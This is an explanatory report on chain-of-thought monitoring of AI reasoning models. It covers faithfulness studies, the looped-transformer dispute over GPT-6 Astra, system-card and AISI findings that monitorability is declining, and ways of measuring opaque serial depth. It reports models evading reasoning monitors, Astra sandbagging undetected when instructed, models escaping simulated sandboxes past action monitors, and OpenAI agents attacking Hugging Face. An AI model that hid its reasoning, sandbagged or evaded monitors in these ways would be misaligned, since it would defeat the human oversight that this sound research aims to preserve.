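Two studies from the summer of 2025 tested the claim that models must reason in writing to complete some tasks. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, published by Google DeepMind in July, found that models had difficulty avoiding detection on such tasks. Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning to try to make the reasoning less faithful.

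In August, METR published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which Lanham co-wrote. The researchers adapted Anthropic's test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. They replaced the multiple-choice questions with 199 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and used only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. A model that got one right after seeing a clue had almost certainly used the clue.

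The change mattered because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on a set of these questions without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Some of what the original test counted as unfaithfulness may therefore have been lucky guessing, and Anthropic had tried to correct for this in its later work.

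METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer outright, and others required the model to do arithmetic or solve a puzzle. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, the researchers asked each model to solve them immediately, without writing out its reasoning. They counted a clue as needing written reasoning if the model answered correctly no more than 1% of the time. Every model could immediately use the three types of clue that METR had copied from Anthropic.

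METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning. It found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even these may have been labelling errors. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model passes if it works through the clue's arithmetic, even if it misstates where the numbers came from. Under the stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

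Anthropic had found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to contradict METR's finding. But METR made the clue itself harder, while Anthropic made the question harder and kept the hint easy, so the model had no greater need to write about the hint.

METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether the first model had used a clue. It saw the mathematics problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the original prompt or any clue in it. It detected 99.3% of the cases of clue use and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the runs without a clue. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, so it could often detect clue use even when the written reasoning was unfaithful.

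These rates would still produce many false alarms where misbehaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, the detector would flag 993 real cases and about 38,000 innocent ones in every million runs. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor can still be useful if the model can easily be made to try again. If a person has to investigate each alarm, 38 false alarms for each real case could be too many.

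The detection rates may also overstate how well the method works. METR had to push the models hard to use the clues, which made some of their reasoning odd and so easier to recognise. The runs with and without clues also used different kinds of prompt, whereas a monitor in ordinary use has to tell good from bad behaviour on similar tasks. Google DeepMind's study has a different weakness, because it prompted models to reason in their ordinary output. METR thought this reasoning could look more faithful than a reasoning model's private text, since developers train ordinary output to be informative.

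### How readable the reasoning was

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind study, examined whether current models' reasoning met the basic requirement that people can follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and on coverage, which is whether the text contains every step the person would need to reach the same answer. The study used difficult tests in mathematics, science and abstract puzzles. It graded reasoning only when the answer was correct, so that a model's confusion on problems beyond its ability would not affect the result. The table gives the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

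| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched to Chinese, and GPT-OSS occasionally gave an answer that never appeared in its reasoning. The researchers tested the grader by deliberately damaging some of the texts, and the scores fell as expected. A second grader gave similar results.

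A high score does not prove that a model used the reasoning it wrote, because the text can contain a complete solution even if the model found the answer some other way. The measure is better suited to detecting change, since a new architecture that moved reasoning steps out of the text would probably lower the coverage score.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), from December, measured how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour. It used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in all, of three kinds:

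- In intervention tests, researchers changed something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell why the behaviour had changed.
- In process tests, experts listed the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to tell which steps the model had taken.
- In outcome tests, researchers could check a property of the result directly, such as whether the model had cheated, and the monitor had to predict it.

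The main score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and answers. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, though not on some tests, such as one of whether a model reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped, mainly because of what it wrote in its new chain of thought before replying.

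OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning reduced monitorability, as Korbak and colleagues had feared. Over two large training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs at one company are limited evidence, and OpenAI said much larger runs could have a different effect.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold and compared them at the same level of ability. A small model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. A larger network does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen outside the chain of thought. Choosing the smaller model requires more inference-time compute and may slightly reduce performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend.

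If the relationship holds more widely, this plan benefited because the 2020 forecast of model size was wrong. A developer who followed Kaplan's rule would have built much larger models, which could have done more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Little control over the text

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models could control their reasoning when asked. A model that cannot do this on request may also find it difficult when it is trying to hide something. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction.

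Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their chain of thought, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, the control score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. The trend looked favourable for oversight because developers were increasing both reasoning length and reinforcement learning at the time.

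The result supports the weaker claim about propensity. Models with little control over their reasoning may reveal things they did not need to write down. But following an arbitrary style rule is only a proxy for hiding a harmful plan, and a model could be bad at the first and better at the second. OpenAI did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low in more capable models. It began publishing the scores with each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, as an early warning.

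## OpenAI's Astra: a looped transformer and less reasoning in text

OpenAI had welcomed low control scores in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra, released that September, followed instructions about its own reasoning text far more often than earlier models. It could also solve harder problems without writing anything down. A few days before the release, the technology news site The Information had reported that Astra was a looped transformer, a design that does more computation before it produces each token. Many researchers suspected the new architecture would make models harder to monitor. OpenAI said the decline in monitorability had other causes.

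### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times on each token before it predicts the next one. Researchers also call this recurrent depth, and the idea goes back to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that has 22 layers:

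1. The model turns each token into a vector, as any transformer does.
2. The vectors go through layers 1 to 22, each of which has its own parameters.
3. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1, and the vectors pass through all 22 layers again.
4. The model uses the result of the second pass to predict the next token.

The model stores parameters for only 22 layers but runs them twice, so its forward pass is 44 layers deep. It writes no text between the two runs, so an overseer cannot read what it had worked out by the end of the first.

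Looping saves parameters but not arithmetic. If the looped layers have P parameters and the model runs them R times, the usual rule for compute in use becomes:

compute for each token ≈ 2 × P × R

Nanbeige's model therefore takes about as much computation to run as an ordinary model with 44 layers. It also needs as much memory for the vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens, because each pass needs its own set. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the passes, which halved this memory but made the model worse.

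By one estimate, looping still makes sense for a developer who is short of memory, but not for one who is short of computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written the day after The Information's report, quotes the estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many parameters. A looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would then match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. But if it looped all its layers, it would need as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion parameters.

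In a press report, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) wrote that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka's count shows no such saving between two models that run the same number of layers. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes the benefits as unclear for large mixture-of-experts models when the looped and ordinary versions get equal compute.

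### Why most models loop only a few times

The Information linked Astra to *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Geiping and colleagues. Their model, Huginn, ran its looped layers about 32 times on average during training and could run them up to 64 times afterwards. Later open models have used far fewer loops.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
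| Ouro-Thinking | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 2026 | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion of them active | 2 |

The figures for Huginn and Loopie come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post on Astra's architecture. The summary calls Loopie the largest looped model published by September 2026.

Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop helped a little but slowed training and made it less stable. He et al. report that in large mixture-of-experts models, the gains from extra loops shrink quickly, and more loops can make the model worse. They give two reasons. Each loop adds its output to the same vector, so the numbers in the vector grow and its contents drift. The router also tends to pick the same experts on every loop, so extra loops add computation but little that is new.

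In some designs, the number of loops, and so the number of layers a token goes through, depends on the text. The Universal Transformer can stop early on an easy token and continue on a hard one. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, uses a small router to set how many passes each token gets.

### The report and Pachocki's reply

On 1 September 2026, Amir Efrati of The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. The technique had improved Astra's performance, but Astra and similar models would reveal less of their thinking as a result. Efrati added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, where OpenAI was limiting the technique. People inside and outside the company were more worried about what would happen if developers took it further.

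The report caused immediate alarm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that, if it was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Critics feared that the model would reason in "neuralese", meaning internal vectors that people cannot read. They also had a recent example of readable reasoning being useful. In July, OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation, said that it had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

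Pachocki replied within hours that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo were also co-authors, so people on both sides of the dispute had signed the same warning. According to The Information, the paper had cited Geiping and colleagues' work on latent reasoning.

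The figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the report very bad if true. After Pachocki's reply, he called it "great news" that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Hashim (2026) reasoned in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that if each step of Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

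Pachocki did not say outright whether Astra loops, and OpenAI has not published the design. Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. The post on Astra's architecture guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. It assumes that Astra has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4, though at least half as many. If it has half as many, four full loops would make it exactly twice as deep as GPT-4.

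A model's total depth probably matters more to an overseer than how the model reaches it. A model that runs 32 layers twice can take as many steps in a row as one that runs 64 layers once. The post suggests the looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, because shared parameters limit what the second pass can do.

### Adding loops later

Greenblatt answered that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops, set low for now. Developers cannot easily add ordinary layers to a finished model, and training a very deep one from the start is slow and expensive. A looped model might be trained cheaply with few loops and then run with many. Huginn is some evidence for this, because Geiping and colleagues rarely trained it with 64 loops, yet it could use that many afterwards.

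Greenblatt asked OpenAI whether Astra could run at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether it would then perform better. He also asked whether the design made it natural to add far more loops in a later model. Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was concerned about the precedent, because even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".

Research published since then supports both sides. He and colleagues describe fading gains that would discourage developers from adding loops, but they also propose a remedy. Their method limits how much each loop can change the vector, feeds the original input back in at every loop, and gives each loop its own router so that it uses different experts. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a tiny model (7 million parameters) that learns which results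 from earlier loops to keep. It was still improving on very hard Sudoku puzzles after more than 20,000 steps. A Sudoku solver is very different from a language model, but the result weakens the argument that loops stop helping after the first few.

Other developers followed. On 20 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released an open model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) advertises that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens appeals to customers, but it also gives an overseer less to read.

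### What the system card measured

OpenAI published its own measurements in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reviewed them in *astra is hard to monitor*. The clearest change was in control over the chain of thought. The table gives the share of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long that followed an instruction about how to write them.

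| Model | Share that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In March, OpenAI found that control fell during reinforcement learning. Korbak, who had since moved to OpenAI, later reported that control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning.

A high score does not necessarily mean that a model can hide things. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compares different kinds of control with monitorability across twelve models. Models that were better at leaving things out of their reasoning on request were sometimes harder to monitor, while those better at adding things or changing the style were mostly easier to monitor. An average over all these instructions, such as 60.9%, can therefore obscure how well a model leaves things out, which is the ability that matters to an overseer.

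OpenAI also measured monitorability more directly, with three kinds of monitor. One saw only the chain of thought, another saw only the model's actions and outputs, and the third saw everything. The monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less misbehaviour in Astra than in earlier models, partly because Astra writes less. Monitoring actions and outputs alone worked better than before. Korbak said monitors that see both, which OpenAI uses in practice, still work reliably.

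Mowshowitz observes that some tests showed almost no decline, and that the drop was concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might have a reason not to reveal its thinking. Those tasks may also require the least written reasoning, so the pattern does not prove that the model was deliberately hiding its thinking.

Monitoring a model's actions cannot fully make up for having less of its reasoning in text. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions look like an honest failure. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when told to, and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried.

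The results gave more support to the claim that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra a mathematical side task that required written reasoning, and a monitor that had full access and was told to look for such a task always detected it. OpenAI inferred that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought. Mowshowitz considers this too generous, because a task may require written reasoning that doesn't reveal its purpose.

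### Problems solved without writing

The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before release, estimated that without writing any chain of thought (no-CoT), Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes.

Subramani, who ran a separate test of Astra, reports that earlier models had managed only 2 to 3 minutes and that the figure had been doubling about once a year. At that rate, reaching 30 minutes should have taken three to four years. Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general level of ability, so 30 minutes is roughly three to six times that estimate.

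The institute warned that the estimate might be too high because Astra may have seen test problems during training, a problem known as contamination. It also had little time for testing and could not finish evaluating how well Astra could be monitored when acting as an agent.

Subramani at first thought contamination was the best explanation, and wrote new questions to test this. Each requires several facts in sequence. The simplest version of one question gives the model a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Longer versions make the model work out the city first. Subramani told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to answer immediately and checked that neither had used any reasoning tokens.

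| How the question identified the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on a named river | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital downstream on the longest river through a named town | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with the town given only as a scientist's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Across 24 prompts and 540 attempts per model, Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Contamination probably doesn't explain this, so at least part of the improvement is real.

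The test does not confirm the 30-minute figure. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer the questions Astra got wrong in less than two minutes. Questions of this kind are especially hard to answer without notes, and a model may use shortcuts in mathematics that do not help with questions about airports and rivers. Subramani also calls the study unsystematic. It is good evidence that Astra can reason more than Sol without writing, but not a reliable measure of how much more.

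### What the institute had expected in May

Four months before Astra, the institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) forecast that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) summarizes the warning as saying that some of the most useful monitoring techniques "could degrade as AI develops". The experts behind the May report had disagreed about whether architectures that reason in hidden states would prevail, so the forecast did not depend on any one design becoming dominant.

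On 2 December 2026 the institute compared this forecast with its tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The May forecast was therefore right about the direction of change but underestimated how quickly some of these properties would weaken.

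AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and control their reasoning text better when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. OpenAI had found that monitoring Astra's actions worked better than before, so how well this kind of monitoring works seems to depend heavily on the task. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

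These results cover more than one model, so the architecture reported for Astra cannot explain the whole trend unless other developers have also adopted looping without announcing it.

### Competing explanations

Pachocki attributes the decline to several factors, none of which is a change in architecture. Reasoning models now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning mixes with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes the boundary between supervised text and unsupervised reasoning less clear. Models are also becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and improvements in pretraining make them much more capable without written reasoning.

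Korbak was more definite, attributing the drop to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture changes or training that directly targeted the chain of thought. He had found that control over the text correlated strongly with no-CoT capability across a few generations of models.

Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the decline, but thinks the decline is too large for capability to be the only cause. As far as he could tell, nobody had predicted a drop this large, and the effect of reinforcement learning on control had changed direction since March. He suggests several possible causes besides looping. OpenAI might have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, as Anthropic had done with some of its models. Training data might also now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning.

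Subramani objects that greater intelligence is an explanation only if someone says what lets the model take more steps without writing them out. Looping is one possible mechanism. If a model finds an intermediate answer late in its first pass, the early layers can look up a fact about it in the second. An ordinary model of the same depth would need a second copy of that fact in its later layers. Two loops would therefore help more with chains of facts than one would expect from the depth figure. But Astra and Sol probably differ in training as well as design, so one cannot tell from Subramani's comparison which difference mattered.

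OpenAI published a fuller study on 10 November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), on which Pachocki was a senior author and Korbak an author, looked at two proxies for monitorability and what raises each of them:

- No-CoT capability rises as a model gets better at predicting text in pretraining, and some changes of architecture raise it too.
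- Control over the chain of thought can rise with reinforcement learning and with training on data that models generated.

OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect, but concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. This supports Pachocki's claim that monitorability would have declined without any change in architecture. It fits less well with Korbak's September statement, since it accepts that architecture can contribute. It also contradicts the hope from March that more reinforcement learning would keep control low.

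draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with better pretraining can do more without writing, and likewise argues that looping can add to this.

Pretraining may explain some of the gap Mowshowitz noticed. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, without a matching jump in general capability. If no-CoT capability follows pretraining loss, a model from this period would be well above a trend based on dates or on general ability, even if it had no loops.

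The two causes are hard to separate, however, because looping improves pretraining. A looped model predicts text better than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters, so part of the reduction in loss may be due to the architecture. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to compare looped and ordinary models with equal loss.

### Architecture or scale

The 2025 plan has become much less reliable but has not failed completely. Most of the loss seems to come from scale and training. The plan's central architectural claim was that a model's number of layers limits how much it can work out before it has to write. If Pachocki's figure is right, that limit has at most doubled since GPT-4, and Astra still could not hide reasoning that it needed to write.

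Models can now do more within the limit. OpenAI now considers better pretraining a main reason that models need to write less. Korbak and colleagues did not include it in their 2025 list of threats. Looping probably contributed too, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September that chain-of-thought monitoring had always been too brittle to rely on for long-term safety, whatever the architecture. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the monitoring the best current tool and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. He was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he did worry that developers would later use many more loops.

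If architecture were the main cause, developers could restore monitorability by giving up looping and accepting a somewhat worse or more expensive model. If the cause is pretraining, they would have to give up some of the improvements that make each new model worth building. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case for this reason.

Training may recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it also improved monitoring of models they had not degraded. Such training can change what a model tends to write down, but it would not stop a more capable model from solving the same problem without writing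 out its reasoning.

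## Measuring how much a model can reason without writing

Pachocki defended Astra by comparing its computational depth with GPT-4's, but did not explain how OpenAI counts depth. Six months earlier, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a standard way to count it. The plan to read models' chains of thought depended on a forecast that developers would keep building models that can do little reasoning between written tokens. An agreed measure of how much reasoning a model can do between tokens would let developers check a new design before training it, instead of relying on the forecast.

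### Counting steps instead of layers

The number of layers is an obvious but ambiguous measure, because it depends on what people call a layer. Attention takes more steps than a single matrix multiplication, and it is unclear whether normalisation should count as a separate layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead used circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require.

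Researchers can measure how much a model can reason without writing by treating its network as a circuit of very simple parts, called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Any number of gates can work at the same time, but each has to wait for its inputs. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of three, because gates can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one number is left. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

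Researchers measure opaque serial depth by first marking every point in the computation that a person can read, such as the prompt and each written token. They then find the longest path between two of these points that doesn't pass through another.

Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without a size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit. Nobody can search every possible circuit, so researchers calculate the depth of one they know works. The result is an upper bound, because the true depth may be lower.

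Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer, 2 steps.** Each neuron multiplies the input by a weight, then sets the result to zero if it is negative.
- **Second hidden layer, 4 steps.** Each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (one step, since the multiplications happen together), adds the four products (two steps), and sets a negative result to zero (one step).
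- **Output, 3 steps.** The network multiplies four inputs by weights and adds the products.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening each hidden layer from four neurons to 4,096 would lengthen each sum from two steps to 12 and raise the depth only to 29. Width therefore adds very little depth, while each additional hidden layer of four neurons would add four steps.

The same pattern holds for real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 family, using the longest text each model accepts.

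| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds eight steps for the smallest model.

Calculating a bound by hand can take several hours for a new design, so the researchers also released a program that produces one in seconds from a model's code. Its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it follows the code as written and misses some shortcuts. The program needs only the model's design, so a developer could use it before spending anything on training.

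### How depth grows in different architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows as a model gets more layers (L), wider vectors (D) or longer texts (T). The table applies their formulas to a hypothetical model with 50 layers, vectors 1,024 numbers wide and a text of 32,768 tokens. The table leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios between its rows are meaningful.

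| Architecture | Depth grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 1,250 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 328,180 |
| Continuous latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | 1,000 × L × (log T + log D) | 1,250,000 |
| Persistent opaque memory | No limit set by L, T or D | – |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | L × (log T + log D) | 1,250 |

In an ordinary transformer, every written token can be read, so a chain of computation with no readable step cannot extend beyond one forward pass. Writing more tokens therefore does not increase the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest such chain.

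A recurrent network passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, so an opaque path can run through every token in the text as well as up through the layers. The path can go up through the layers only once, so the formula adds the number of layers to the number of tokens instead of multiplying them.

In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each step runs through every layer again, so a thousand steps allow a thousand times as much serial computation as a single pass, without any written text. Meta's experimental COCONUT (2024) works this way.

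A model with persistent opaque memory stores vectors after one task and reads them during another. It can process them and store the result, so a single stored item may depend on any amount of earlier hidden work. Counting how often the model has written to its memory would give an upper limit on that work, but the limit would probably be too high to reassure anyone.

A text diffusion model produces a whole passage at once and revises it over several steps. If people can read each draft, the depth of the model's unwritten reasoning is that of a single forward pass, because each step starts from readable text. Otherwise, the depth has to include all the steps.

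The measurement therefore depends on which points count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not define exactly. They suggest two kinds of evidence: whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is stored at that point, and whether developers trained that point to imitate human writing or to look good to people, without strong pressure towards anything else. Reinforcement learning for reasoning adds pressure of this other kind. In early 2026 they judged that pressure still weak enough for the chain of thought to count as readable, but expected that this could change if developers scaled up the reinforcement learning.

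### DiffusionGemma

In June 2026, Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, and some of the company's researchers examined how much of its reasoning people could follow. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it writes:

1. The model reads the prompt and fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens.
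2. It runs a forward pass over the whole canvas and predicts a token for each position. Early positions can use information from later ones.
3. It keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones.
4. It passes the canvas to the next step, together with a vector for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model considers each one.
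5. It repeats this up to 48 times, though it usually stops after 12 to 16. For a longer answer, it then starts a new canvas.

People can read the tokens on the canvas but not the averaged vectors. Engels and colleagues used the Google DeepMind program to calculate the depth under both assumptions.

| Model | Calculated depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
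| DiffusionGemma, if the steps between drafts are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes all 48 steps, so in ordinary use it would be about a third as large. (The same calculations gave the dense Gemma 4 31B a depth of only 13,750, which counts against the earlier suggestion that mixture-of-experts models are shallower.)

To find out which assumption was closer to the truth, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors, each of which normally blends the whole vocabulary. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science when they kept only the token probabilities above 3%, or only those of the eight most likely tokens. On average, then, the model needs little from these vectors beyond a short list of candidate words.

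A list of words could still serve as a private code, so Engels and colleagues checked what the words were, using answers to 800 real user prompts. They counted a word as explained if it matched or resembled a word in the final text within ten places of the same position. With the 3% cut-off, this explained more than 85% of the words even at the first step, so most of the words appear to be guesses about the answer. But the test is generous, because a comma would count as explained whenever the final text had a comma nearby. With the eight most likely tokens, many words remained unexplained, especially in late steps. The researchers think these were mostly noise but could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

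They also ran OpenAI's monitorability tests, and a monitor that read the finished text did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. But most of these answers took many canvases, and DiffusionGemma works like an ordinary model between canvases, passing only readable text from one to the next. A model with a much larger canvas could do all its reasoning within one canvas. On the only public test in which a monitor has to catch a model cheating, DiffusionGemma never cheated, so the monitor's performance on the two models could not be compared.

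In individual examples, the finished text did leave out steps. In one, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the digit it had used was missing from the finished answer. In another example, the model stated how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first wrote 9, then changed this to 8 after filling in the reasoning further down the canvas.

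Both examples are harmless, and the drafts show what happened. To read every draft, an overseer would need a monitor that processed many times as much text, which would cost more. Engels and colleagues favour the lower depth figure but say their argument "is not airtight". They expect that different training, such as a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the vectors much harder to read.

### Redwood's rule for a readable point

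Researchers at Redwood Research wanted a rule that would require less judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose one, an earlier version of which appeared on Redwood's blog in September, about a week after the report on Astra. They call their measure NLS depth, and count a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions:

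- Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people can understand at that point. This can include code and images as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with a fixed purpose. Invented tokens, vectors and blends of several tokens do not qualify.
- Developers have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

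They add that training must not pass gradients back through the point. Otherwise, small adjustments could turn the output into whatever was most useful to the next step, regardless of what it meant to a person.

Under this rule, DiffusionGemma has a high depth because its vectors are blends of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues accept that researchers can often work out what the vectors contain, but they doubt that doing so can fully replace readable text, and they expect it to work less well on larger models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had taken the opposite view of blends, at least for models trained in the usual way, partly because blended reasoning seems to follow only a few paths in practice. The two groups therefore count steps the same way but can reach very different totals for the same model.

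Under Redwood's rule, a model's NLS depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns its chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that anyone who has the model's design and training plan can work out the figure before training starts. They also recommend measuring monitorability, because a company could report a low NLS depth for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

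They also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Several small operations then fit into one gate, and the depth falls. For an ordinary transformer, the result is roughly:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

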